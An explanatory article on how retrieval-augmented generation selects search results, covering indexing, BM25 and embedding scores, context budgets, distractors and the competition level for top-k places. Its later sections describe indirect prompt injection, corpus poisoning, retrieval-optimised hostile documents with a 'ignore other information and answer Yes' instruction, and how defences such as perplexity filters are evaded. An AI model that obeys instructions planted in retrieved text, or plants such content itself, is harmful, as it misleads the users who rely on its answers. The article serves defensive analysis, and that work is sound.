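# How context limits and index exclusion decide which search results a language model reads

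## How does a web page or document end up in a model's answer?

A large language model can answer a question from what it learned in training or from documents that a search step fetches when a user asks the question. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Google Search's AI answers use it, as do ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot when they search the web. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the main reasons for using RAG: models often state false things with complete certainty, their training data leaves out private files such as medical records, and that data stops at a fixed date. Retraining is a poor way to keep a model current because it takes weeks or months, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found in its remedies decision in the Google search monopoly case.

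Ordinary software around the model, rather than the model itself, does the searching. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It builds the prompt, calls outside tools and processes what they return. The model takes in the finished prompt as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. It advises developers whose whole collection is smaller than that to put all of it in the prompt and skip the search. The web is too large for this. The window must also hold instructions, the conversation so far, tool records and the answer, and the space left for retrieved text is called the context budget.

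### From the web to the index

Most of the work on a question such as "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", one of Google's own examples, happens before anyone types it. Programs called crawlers visit public pages, follow the links on them, and collect the text in a searchable index. According to Google's *How Google Search organizes information*, its index covers hundreds of billions of web pages and is well over 100 million gigabytes in size. A company's private collection may not need crawling. Cloudflare's *How AI Search works*, the documentation of a search service for developers, describes a built-in store that indexes files as users upload them.

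A search can return only pages that are in its index, however the lawn question is worded. Google tells website owners, in its guide to generative AI features, that a page can appear in those features only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show it in Search with a snippet.

Many systems split documents into chunks before indexing them and retrieve each chunk separately. Jurafsky and Martin give 100 tokens as a typical length, while OpenAI's documentation for its file search tool lists a default of 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400 between neighbouring chunks. Chunks can lose context that a search needs to find them. Anthropic gives the example of a chunk that reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter". It doesn't identify the company or the quarter, so a search for either may miss it. To address this, Anthropic suggests having a model write a sentence or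 two of context and attach it to each chunk before indexing.

For keyword search, the system builds an inverted index. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists every chunk that contains a given word, such as "lawn", along with the number of times the word occurs in each. For search by meaning, the system uses an embedding model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers, which it stores.

### From the question to a list of candidates

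The harness often rewrites the user's question before searching. In what Google calls query fan-out, the model generates several related queries that run at the same time. For the lawn question, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", so a page about herbicides can reach the answer even though the user never mentioned them. OpenAI's file search also splits complex questions into parallel searches. In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026), a language model rephrases the question in the vocabulary of medical textbooks, and the system searches with both the original and the rephrased question.

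Each query then needs a score against the stored chunks. The usual keyword score is BM25. In Jurafsky and Martin's form, the score of a document $d$ for a query $q$ is

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N}{\text{df}_t}\cdot\frac{\text{tf}_{t,d}}{k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{|d_{\text{avg}}|}\right)+\text{tf}_{t,d}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents, $\text{df}_t$ the number that contain the word $t$, and $\text{tf}_{t,d}$ the count of $t$ in $d$. The first factor gives rare words more weight. The second rises with repetition but levels off, and it is lower for long documents. The settings $k$ and $b$ control those two effects, with $k=1.2$ and $b=0.75$ as reasonable values. (*(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025) has another common version, with an extra factor of $k+1$ on top. That multiplies every score by the same amount and leaves the order alone.)

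Suppose a collection holds 1,000 chunks of equal length, with "lawn" in 100 of them and "weeds" in 10. With logarithms to base 10, "lawn" has weight 1 and "weeds" has weight 2. For the query "lawn weeds", a chunk that contains each word once scores $1/2.2 + 2/2.2 \approx 1.36$. A chunk about lawn tennis that repeats "lawn" ten times and never mentions weeds scores $10/11.2 \approx 0.89$, so it ranks lower despite the repetition.

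A third chunk, on getting dandelions out of turf, answers the question well and scores zero, because it shares no word with the query. Embeddings exist to fix this. The embedding model gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and the search compares two such lists, or vectors, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question has the vector (4, 3), the dandelion chunk (3, 4) and the tennis chunk (0, 5). All three vectors have length 5. The dandelion chunk scores $(12+12)/25 = 0.96$ and the tennis chunk $15/25 = 0.6$, so the dandelion chunk now correctly ranks higher.

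Embeddings have the opposite weakness. Anthropic notes that an embedding search for "Error code TS-999" may find pages about error codes in general but miss the one that contains the exact string, which BM25 would catch. Many systems run both searches and merge the two rankings, and OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes a setting that lets developers choose how much each one counts. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* says that Web IQ instead searches by meaning first and recovers exact matches in later stages. It says the infrastructure behind Web IQ also powers Copilot and ChatGPT.

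### From a hundred candidates to ten

A second scoring step, the reranker, often reorders the merged list of candidates. Embedding search is fast because it compares the question's vector with chunk vectors computed in advance. A typical reranker runs the question and the chunk through a model together, so it can weigh every word of one against every word of the other. This is more accurate but far too slow for a whole collection, so the reranker scores only the candidates. The system then keeps the k highest-ranked results, the top-k, and drops the rest.

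| Stage | Round number | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in a web index | hundreds of billions | Google Search |
| Candidate list | about a hundred | up to 150 in Anthropic's tests and in the medical study |
| Results in the context | about ten | 6 in the medical study, 20 in Anthropic's tests, at most 20 by default in OpenAI's file search |

The funnel combines figures from different kinds of search. The top row comes from a web search engine, and the rows below it come from searches of much smaller document collections, which count chunks rather than documents, so several results may come from one document. The evidence on the last step is looser for web search, but it suggests similar numbers. Eddy Cue of Apple, a witness in the Google case, described a model that reads "the first 10 hits, let's call it". PPC Land, a trade publication on search advertising, reports that Microsoft's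 service for connecting AI agents to Bing returns five results by default and fifty at most. Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, which according to the court retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Search, making it faster but somewhat lower in quality.

Each step changes which texts are retrieved. In Anthropic's tests, a plain embedding search left 5.7% of the relevant documents out of the top 20. Adding context to the chunks reduced that to 3.7%, then adding BM25 reduced it to 2.9%, and adding a reranker reduced it to 1.9%. These figures don't measure what other text was retrieved along with the relevant documents.

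The harness now assembles the context. In the simplest form it pastes the chosen passages one after another and adds a line such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", followed by the question. The model then writes its answer $x_1,\dots,x_n$ one token at a time. Jurafsky and Martin write the probability of the whole answer as

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p\big(x_i \mid R(q);\ \text{prompt};\ q;\ x_{<i}\big)$$

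where $R(q)$ stands for the retrieved passages and $x_{<i}$ for the answer so far. Every token of the answer depends on the passages, and they sit in the same stretch of text as the developer's instructions and the user's question. The formula has no term for how far a passage deserves trust. A Microsoft witness told the court much the same about products, namely that they treat search results as fact, so bad results make for bad answers. An agent, a model that decides for itself when to search, may go round this loop several times for one question, and every round fills places in the context again.

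### Two kinds of hostile text

To change the answer about lawns, it can be enough to get a text into the model's context, without changing the model or the user's question. There are two main ways to use a place in the context.

Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in a document so that a model that reads it will follow them. A harmless example would be a lawn-care page with a line at the bottom telling AI assistants to end every answer with the word "pineapple". The injection is indirect because the instructions come from the document rather than from the user's question.

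Corpus poisoning adds documents to a searchable collection to change a model's answers. The documents don't need to contain any instructions. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the false answer "Tim Cook". A page that states in ordinary prose that Tim Cook is the CEO may be enough to produce that answer. An attacker could get such a page into a collection by editing Wikipedia or putting up a website, and an employee could add one to a company's internal files.

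The categories overlap because one describes what a text contains and the other describes how an attacker uses the collection. A planted document full of commands belongs to both. The difference matters mostly for detection. Zou and colleagues point out that detectors can identify injected instructions quite reliably, whereas a false sentence about a chief executive looks like any other sentence about one.

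Hostile text has to meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues derive for poisoning and which also apply to injection. The retrieval condition is that the text lands among the top-k results for the question. The generation condition is that it changes the output once it is in the context. Zou and colleagues make the second condition stricter than necessary by requiring the model to give the false answer when the hostile text is the only thing in its context. A text that fails this test might still change an answer in combination with others.

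The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would be easy to retrieve but would answer nothing. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts, one to match the question and one to carry the false answer. They added five such texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones and got the false answer they wanted for 97% of the target questions. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones. The retrieval finding depends less on the model, and it shows that even a very large collection does not by itself keep a hostile text out of the top few results.

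Written as probabilities, the conditions multiply:

$$P(\text{attack succeeds})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{output changes}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Exposure is the share of questions for which a hostile page enters the model's context, whether or not the page then misleads the model. If exposure is 10% and the page misleads the model on half of those questions, it causes wrong answers to 5% of all questions. A defender can reduce either rate, and reducing either to zero prevents all of these errors.

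### Where a defender can act

An operator can first exclude a page before indexing, by refusing it at the crawl or the upload, or can delete it from the index later. This index exclusion reduces the page's exposure to zero for every query. Researchers have paid it little attention. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 135 works by the point in the pipeline where they act. Of 64 papers on attacks, 42 start by planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of 56 papers on defences focus mainly on that stage, by checking where stored content came from or tracing a bad answer back to the passage that caused it.

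At the ranking stage, the defender leaves the page in the index but makes it less likely to appear in results, for instance by giving more weight to credible sources. The page can still appear for a query with few good competitors.

The last chance to keep a text from the model is when the system chooses what to put in the context. A filter at this stage checks the candidates for one query and holds back the suspicious ones. A page quarantined this way stays in the index, so the filter has to catch it again each time a query brings it up. Xu and colleagues count 12 papers on defences that act during retrieval, a group that covers both ranking and this kind of filtering. Many of the filters, they note, rely on hostile texts looking odd in some way, though fluent ones often don't.

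Once the model has read a hostile page, a defence can only target the generation condition. Developers can train the model to discount misleading passages, or have it process each passage separately so that a bad one cannot affect how it processes the others. These defences form the largest group in the survey, with 21 papers. (The remaining 19 deal with who may see private documents, which is a different problem.) Many of the defences need extra computation or access to the model's internals, and they have to work on every question for which the hostile page has already taken a place among the passages the model reads.

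## How many search results can a model read and use at once?

A search usually gives the model about ten results, although many context windows have room for far more. The number depends on what fits in the window, how much text the model can use well, and how much time and money each extra result takes. A model that accepts a million tokens may still give worse answers when given that many. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of long-input tests, therefore treats three quantities separately: how much text a model accepts, what it can do with that text, and how its performance falls as the input grows.

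### What fits in the window

Take a model with a window of 200,000 tokens. The developer's instructions use 10,000 of them, the conversation and tool records use 60,000, and the harness keeps 20,000 free for the answer. This leaves a context budget of 110,000 tokens, which is enough for 22 web pages of 5,000 tokens each or 220 chunks of 500. In general, the number of texts that fit is

$$k_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{W-I-C-A}{s}\right\rfloor$$

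where $W$ is the window, $I$ the instructions, $C$ the conversation and tool records, $A$ the room for the answer and $s$ the size of each text, all in tokens. The brackets mean rounding down.

The conversation and tool records change most in size. If they grow to 120,000 tokens, the budget for search results shrinks to 50,000 tokens, and only 10 pages fit. With a million-token window and the original deductions, 182 pages would fit.

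Cutting pages into chunks lets the harness draw on more pages, but both large and small chunks have drawbacks. According to *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Stenzel and colleagues, 2025), large chunks give more context but bring in irrelevant details, and small ones can leave the model with fragments.

With room for 220 chunks, the harness could include all hundred or so candidates, and their ranking would hardly matter. Whether it should depends on how the extra text affects the model's answer.

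### Finding a fact in a long input

Early long-context models often missed text in the middle of their input. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues placed relevant information at different points among other documents and found that accuracy was highest when it came at the beginning or the end. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by more than 30% in the middle and lists six model families that showed this loss, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (Leng, Portes and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on inputs of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Retrieving more documents could improve the answers, but only a handful of the newest models stayed accurate above 64,000 tokens.

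Those models are now out of date, and the best current ones have largely overcome this problem for simple lookups. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and other models on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models scored close to the maximum on recall questions, whose answers are facts stated somewhere in the text, so they can't be missing much in the middle.

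The same models did much worse when the text did not state the answer. Some tasks required them to track a long series of changes, such as which cup a ball is under after many swaps. Others required them to learn a pattern from many examples, such as a chess player's style. On several of the tracking tasks, frontier models were often no better than simple baselines such as guessing. Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code to solve these tasks. An agent in a product might well do so, and the results therefore probably overstate the problem in practice.

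*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found similar results with GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, frontier models did well on several basic tasks, but performance fell sharply as the tasks got harder.

Most questions people type into a search box are closer to recall. One good page is enough to answer a question about weeds in a lawn. A long context is riskier when the model has to combine several results. For example, someone who asks what a phone plan costs now may get an old price list and three later announcements, and the model has to apply the changes in the right order.

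Models below the frontier still lose accuracy on ordinary questions about documents as the context gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points, and only one model lost nothing. Three Llama models from 2024 lost more than 25 points each. Much of the loss came from invented answers. Llama 3.3 70B made up facts about things that appear nowhere in the documents 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000.

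### What happens when the search returns more

Extra search results raise the chance that the context includes the right document, but most of them will be other documents. They also make the input longer, so if accuracy drops, either the length or the number of documents could be the cause.

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, separated the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their total length. They used questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. An example is "What is the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics?" Each question in one dataset, MuSiQue, comes with 20 paragraphs from different articles, and two to four of them contain the necessary facts. Each question in the other, 2WikiMultiHopQA, comes with ten paragraphs and needs two. The remaining paragraphs are about related subjects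 but don't help answer the question.

The researchers removed unhelpful paragraphs in stages, cutting 20 documents to 15, 10, 8 and finally the two to four necessary ones, and in the other dataset cutting 10 to 8, 4 and 2. At each stage they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same articles. The total length stayed the same, and the necessary facts stayed in similar positions. If length were the only difficulty, the scores should not have changed.

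Most models did better with fewer documents, by 5% to 10% on MuSiQue and 10% to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. For example, on MuSiQue questions with 2,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.37 with two to four documents and 0.28 with 20, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answer. Qwen2.5 was the exception, doing about equally well regardless of the number of documents.

Reducing the number of documents also removed the competing articles, though, because all of the added text in the smallest version comes from articles that contain part of the answer. The inputs were also short, averaging about 2,000 tokens, and GPT-4o oddly scored far below the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When Levy and colleagues used random paragraphs instead of related ones, adding documents raised scores on MuSiQue and lowered them on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The study is good evidence that length is only part of the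 difficulty, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy a current model would lose with more documents.

In *On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Vladika and Matthes (2025) looked for the point at which adding results stops helping in an ordinary system, where more results mean more text. They tested eight models on biomedical and encyclopedic questions that call for long answers drawing on the whole context. Answer quality rose steadily up to 15 snippets, then levelled off or fell.

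Models do best with fewer documents when the search is good. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), models generally did best with one or two documents when the paper's own retriever chose them, and with about three when ColBERT, another embedding-based retriever, did. With BM25, a weaker keyword method, accuracy kept improving up to five documents. The paper's explanation is that when the right document usually comes first, adding others only dilutes it. When the right document is often missing from the top results, each additional document is another chance to include it.

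A few unreliable documents in the collection can also limit how many documents a model can use well. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash between 1 and 20 documents, with the more trusted ones ranked first. The share of exactly correct answers was highest with 5 and 10 documents. It was lower with one document, which may not have contained enough information, and with 20, which brought in more contradictions. The differences were small, with every result between 41% and 46%.

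In *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, retrieving more documents made models decline to answer less often, so they gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Accuracy alone can hide the increase in incorrect answers. Retrieving more documents this way is a poor choice where a wrong answer does more harm than "I don't know".

In these studies, the useful number of search results ranges from one to fifteen, depending on the search and the question. Several studies used small or older models, and the newest models may well handle more. A snippet in one study may also be much shorter than a document in another.

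### Why near misses do more harm than random text

Researchers use the term "distractor" for a passage that doesn't help answer the question. For the lawn question, a page about medieval shipping would be easy to ignore, but a page about weeds in vegetable beds would be harder because much of its advice sounds right but could kill the grass.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how distracting such passages are. They gave a model a question $q$ with one irrelevant passage $p$ and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

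$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

Passages without the answer counted as hard distractors if they scored above 0.8 and as weak ones if they scored below 0.2. Llama 3.3 70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly when given only a passage containing the answer, 80.1% with a weak distractor added and 75.2% with a hard one added. Across seven open models, adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points.

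A distractor can mislead a model even if it says nothing false. In one example, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage pointed to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon-3-3B, a small model, gave that film as its answer.

Better search gives a model fewer irrelevant passages, but those that remain tend to be more harmful. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of a ranking were more distracting than those further down, and that a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top five more distracting on average. An irrelevant passage that a reranker places near the top usually resembles an answer, so the model can mistake it for one too.

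In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested larger models by adding either a random document or a hard distractor that a language model had written for the question. The table gives some of the models' scores on two sets of search-based questions.

| Model and test | No distractor | Random document | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
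| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SealQA | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |

Gemini's collapse on MultihopRAG is the most striking result, but the effect varies across the other rows. DeepSeek-R1's score, for example, fell more with random documents than with hard distractors. But averaged over all eleven tests in the benchmark, which also cover reasoning and tool use, hard distractors hurt each of the seven models the most. Text written to distract is probably more harmful than what an ordinary search returns by accident, and it is closer to what an attacker would write.

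In a real system, distractors also add text, so length could still explain part of the harm. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept length nearly constant in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They gave two small models 20 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. In one version, the other 19 were the highest-ranked wrong passages for the question. In the second version, 15 of the 19 came from far down the ranking.

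Phi-2, one of the two models, gave exactly the right answer to 52.5% of questions when given only the right passage. Adding the 19 high-ranked distractors lowered that to 24.5%, and replacing 15 of them raised it to 30.5%, a recovery of 6 of the 28 points lost. The gain also depends on the set-up. When passages were 80 words long instead of 50, the replacement did not improve the other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on this measure.

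The recovery may have been so small because four high-ranked distractors were still there. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, found that the first few do most of the harm, and they give an explanation based on how models weigh text. A model's attention mechanism scores each piece of text and divides a fixed total of attention in proportion to the exponentials of the scores. In their illustration, the right passage scores 9, a hard distractor 8 and an easy one 1. If $h$ of 100 distractors are hard, the right passage receives the share

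$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+h\,e^{8}+(100-h)\,e^{1}}$$

In the illustration, the relevant text gets 97% of the attention with no hard distractors, 21% with ten and 3% with a hundred. The first ten cause most of the drop because each takes as much attention as about 1,100 easy ones. That figure assumes a gap of 7 between the attention scores of hard and easy distractors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 5.83, which makes one hard distractor equivalent to about 340 easy ones.

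The accuracy tests showed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues filled 128,000-token inputs with passages and raised the share of hard distractors from zero to 100%. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total accuracy loss occurred as that share rose from zero to 10%.

To test filtering, Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens, 80% of them from hard distractors, and removed those distractors in steps. For comparison, they removed random passages from an input that was 80% random passages. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved about equally in both cases, so almost all of the improvement came from shortening the input rather than from the choice of passages to remove. Removing the hard distractors was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the text. Gao and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep such passages out of the context than to remove some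 of them afterwards. However, they tested only open models, and their inputs were much longer than ten search results.

### What current search tools return

Published limits for search tools are well below what a large context window could hold. Perplexity's search service, which other companies can connect to their models, returns 10 results per query by default and 20 at most, according to the reseller EmpirioLabs. LiteLLM, a gateway that connects software to many AI services, lists the same maximum. EmpirioLabs lists a default of 4,096 tokens per page, which developers can set from 256 to 8,192.

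Ten results at the default size take 40,960 tokens, or 37% of the 110,000-token budget. Twenty take 81,920 tokens, which still fits. Twenty at the largest size would need 163,840 tokens, which exceeds the budget.

Other companies publish less. OpenAI lets developers choose how much search context its web search tool uses, such as "low", but says this setting does not fix the exact number of tokens or the number of sources. A separate setting controls how much result content the tool can return. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly how many results the model can receive.

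Cost is a reason to have the model read few results even when the context window has room for more. EmpirioLabs charges $0.006 for a search request. If the model that reads the results costs $2 per million input tokens, reading ten pages of 4,096 tokens each costs about 8 cents, more than ten times as much as the search. Filling the whole token budget would cost 22 cents, while reading ten chunks of 500 tokens each would cost 1 cent. Extra text also takes time to process, which delays the start of the answer.

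### Agents that search again and again

An agent can search more than once to answer a question. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, recommends a reasoning model for questions that need several sources, because such a model can refine its searches as it reads the results. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of searches per request, and an example in its documentation sets the cap at five.

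The limit per search matters less for an agent that searches repeatedly, since five searches of ten results each give it fifty. But all the results go into the same context window. At Perplexity's default size, two searches take up 81,920 tokens of the 110,000-token budget, and a third doesn't fit. Five would take up 204,800 tokens, more than the entire 200,000-token window. To continue, the harness has to drop or shorten older results, or filter new ones before adding them.

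When a model searches repeatedly, the total text it processes grows faster than the results it collects. If each of five searches adds 20,000 tokens and the model is called again after each one, it reads 20,000 tokens, then 40,000, and so on up to 100,000. In total, it processes 300,000 tokens to read 100,000 tokens of results, unless the provider stores the processed text between calls.

Anthropic says that with newer versions of its search tool, Claude can write and run code that filters search results before they reach the context window, keeping only the relevant information. Anthropic announced this as the default for the new search tools with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*. Its *Web fetch tool*, which loads individual pages, also supports it. The code can process far more text than the model could read, but a relevance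 filter will still tend to keep near misses because they are about the right subject.

A near-miss result can do more damage in an agent than in a single search. Lee and colleagues gave their reasoning models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. These agents did better than the same models without tools when the inputs were clean, but worse when the context contained distractors. The agents tended to rely on what their tools returned, and a wrong idea from one distractor carried over into later steps and led to searches that brought in more irrelevant text.

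## What decides which pages get the places?

Only the top-k results enter the model's context, so a hostile page has to outscore the k-th best legitimate page. That page's score is called the competition level. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) use it in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* to explain why the same attack works on some questions and fails on others.

### The score to beat

Suppose the model reads five results, and a search about weeds in a lawn gives the best legitimate pages these invented scores:

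| Rank | Page | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | University guide to lawn weeds | 0.84 |
| 2 | Magazine article on restoring a lawn | 0.81 |
| 3 | Comparison of herbicides | 0.79 |
| 4 | Advice on reseeding | 0.76 |
| 5 | Advice on mowing height | 0.74 |
| 6 | Weeds in vegetable beds | 0.71 |

The competition level is 0.74. A hostile page that scores 0.73 stays out, even if it outranks millions of other pages in the index. At 0.75 it takes fifth place and the mowing advice drops out, so the model gains a bad page and loses a good one. For a hostile page $h$ and a question $q$, the condition is

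$$s(q,h) > s_{(k)}(q)$$

where $s$ is the search score and $s_{(k)}(q)$ is the k-th highest score among the legitimate pages.

Each additional place is harder for hostile pages to take. Two hostile pages in the top five leave room for only three legitimate ones, so both must outscore the fourth-ranked legitimate page, which scores 0.76. In general, for $m$ hostile pages to get into the top $k$, they must all outscore the legitimate page at rank $k-m+1$. To take all five places, every hostile page must score above 0.84.

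The score to beat can differ greatly between two questions put to the same index. If someone asks about a rare grass disease, the five best legitimate pages might score 0.70, 0.52, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.38. A hostile page then needs only 0.39 to get a place, which would be far too low for the weeds question. The score to beat also falls when good pages disappear. Without the university guide, it would be 0.71 for the weeds question.

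### One hostile document per question

Chang and colleagues tested how often a hostile document gets a place in the search results. They used 11 public collections that researchers use to compare search methods, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and covering subjects such as medicine and finance. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one document containing an instruction for the model to ignore all other information and answer "Yes". They then checked whether that document was among the five results closest to the question by embedding similarity.

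In its plain form, the document never reached the top five in any collection, as one would expect, since an order to answer "Yes" has nothing to do with medicine or finance. Versions optimised for retrieval, each targeting a single question, reached the top five for 94% of questions on average. Making one with a commercial embedding model cost as little as 21 cents.

The table gives the results for six of the collections.

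| Collection | Type of search | Documents | Optimised text in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | general web questions | 8.8 million | 74.0% |
| FEVER | fact-checking | 5.4 million | 99.8% |
| HotpotQA | questions needing several facts | 5.2 million | 100% |
| TREC-COVID | medical research | 171,000 | 87.6% |
| ArguAna | counterarguments | 87,000 | 77.5% |
| NFCorpus | medical information | 36,000 | 100% |

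Collection size made no visible difference to the attack, which did about equally well on NFCorpus and on FEVER, a collection 150 times larger. The selection rule explains this, since a million extra pages about medieval shipping would not change the score of the fifth-best page about lawns. A larger collection is harder to attack only if it has more good pages on the subject of the question.

The attack tended to fail when competition was higher. On NFCorpus, where it never failed, the competition level averaged about 0.64. On MS MARCO, the average was about 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded.

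The comparison within MS MARCO uses only 100 questions, but it is the better evidence because the collections differ in other ways that could affect the result. For example, NFCorpus queries average about three words, while ArguAna queries are whole arguments of nearly 200 words, which may be harder to match with a short piece of added text.

The finding that plain hostile text was never retrieved applies only to this off-topic instruction. Chang and colleagues also tested false statements about the subject of the question, like the earlier example about the CEO of OpenAI. Without optimisation, these reached the top five for 46% of questions on MS MARCO, 56% on Natural Questions (a collection of real search questions) and 100% on HotpotQA. A false page on the right subject is likely to be retrieved because it uses the same words and ideas as the true ones. It is therefore easier for an attacker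 to spread a false claim than to plant an unrelated command.

### How far the result carries over to real systems

The main test used one embedding model. Chang and colleagues compared it with seven others on FiQA, a collection of financial questions, and the attack's success rate was close to 100% on all eight. The models included commercial ones from OpenAI and Voyage AI and open ones of very different sizes, so choosing a larger or newer embedding model offers little protection.

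Keeping the embedding model secret may help more. In most of the tests, the attacker could query the same model that the search used. When the two models differed, results varied much more. Text optimised for the smallest Qwen model reached the top five for only 10% of questions when the search used OpenAI's model, while text optimised for OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. Chang and colleagues suspect that a successful attacker needs to know, or guess well, what kind of embedding model the target uses.

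The harness's rewording of the user's question was less of an obstacle. In another experiment, AI agents searched a collection of real Enron emails, often replacing the question with their own search phrase. The optimised emails still ranked in the top five at least 98% of the time. On one of the tasks, emails optimised with a simpler method from earlier research did so only 56% of the time.

The study covers only embedding search. Many products combine it with keyword search and then apply a reranker, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. The study's scores also did not depend on which site a document came from. In web search, an anonymous new page may need more than well-chosen words to outrank an established one.

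### Defences that leave the document in the collection

Chang and colleagues also tested three defences, none of which requires removing the document from the collection.

One defence was to reword the question before searching, so that text optimised for the original wording would match less well. On most collections this lowered the attack's retrieval rate by less than 10%. It worked best on TREC-COVID, where the rate fell to about 44%. But when the attacker prepared for several wordings, the rate recovered on every collection. On MS MARCO it reached 79%, higher than the 70% in that experiment with no defence.

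Another defence used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, to find odd writing. A jumble of words has higher perplexity than ordinary prose. On FiQA, legitimate documents averaged 46.6 and hostile ones 154.1, a difference that looks easy to detect. A simple change to the hostile documents lowered their average to 14.4. A filter could perhaps flag unusually low values too, but Chang and colleagues did not test one.

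The third defence was to blank out random words in each document, in the hope of removing those that made the hostile text rank well. With ten words or word pieces blanked out, the hostile document still reached the top five for every question in the FiQA test. Blanking out the specific words that made it rank well noticeably reduced how often it reached the top five, but a defender would not know which words those were, and many were common ones such as "business".

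### Why a test should start with the search

Many studies of manipulated pages put the page straight into the model's context, so they don't test whether a search system would have selected it. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, for example, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took ten products from an Amazon search and added text to the description of the last one. The most effective kind of text moved the product into the model's top five recommendations 91.4% of the time. Without added text, the product never reached the top five, because the four models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, largely kept the order of the search results.

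The 91.4% applies only to products that already have a place in the context. If a page with equally persuasive text entered the context for 10% of questions, its product would reach the top five recommendations for about 9% of all questions.

Text added to a page may also affect whether the page gets a place. *SAGEO Arena*, a test environment by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), measures this by running the whole search again after each change. It holds 171,003 web pages and 2,700 questions. For each question, a keyword search collects 100 candidates, a reranker reorders them, and GPT-5-mini answers from the top ten.

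For each question, Kim and colleagues picked one page from the top ten and had a language model rewrite it without seeing the question. They used ten methods that researchers had proposed for generative engine optimisation, which means getting AI answers to cite a page more often. These methods included adding statistics, quotations or technical terms. The team then put the new version in the index and repeated the search.

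Rewriting the body text pushed 16% of the pages out of the top ten on average. AutoGEO, a method based on what AI search engines had tended to cite, pushed out 42%. Some rewrites replaced ordinary words with rarer ones, such as "eating" with "alimentary routines", so they no longer matched the words people search for. Others were so long that the useful terms made up less of the text. The share of answers that cited the page fell from 50% to 47% on average, although the rewriting was meant to raise it.

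Four earlier benchmarks that Kim and colleagues examined could not have detected this loss, because they kept the rewritten page in the context wherever it would now rank. A method that made a page more persuasive but much harder to find could still score well on them.

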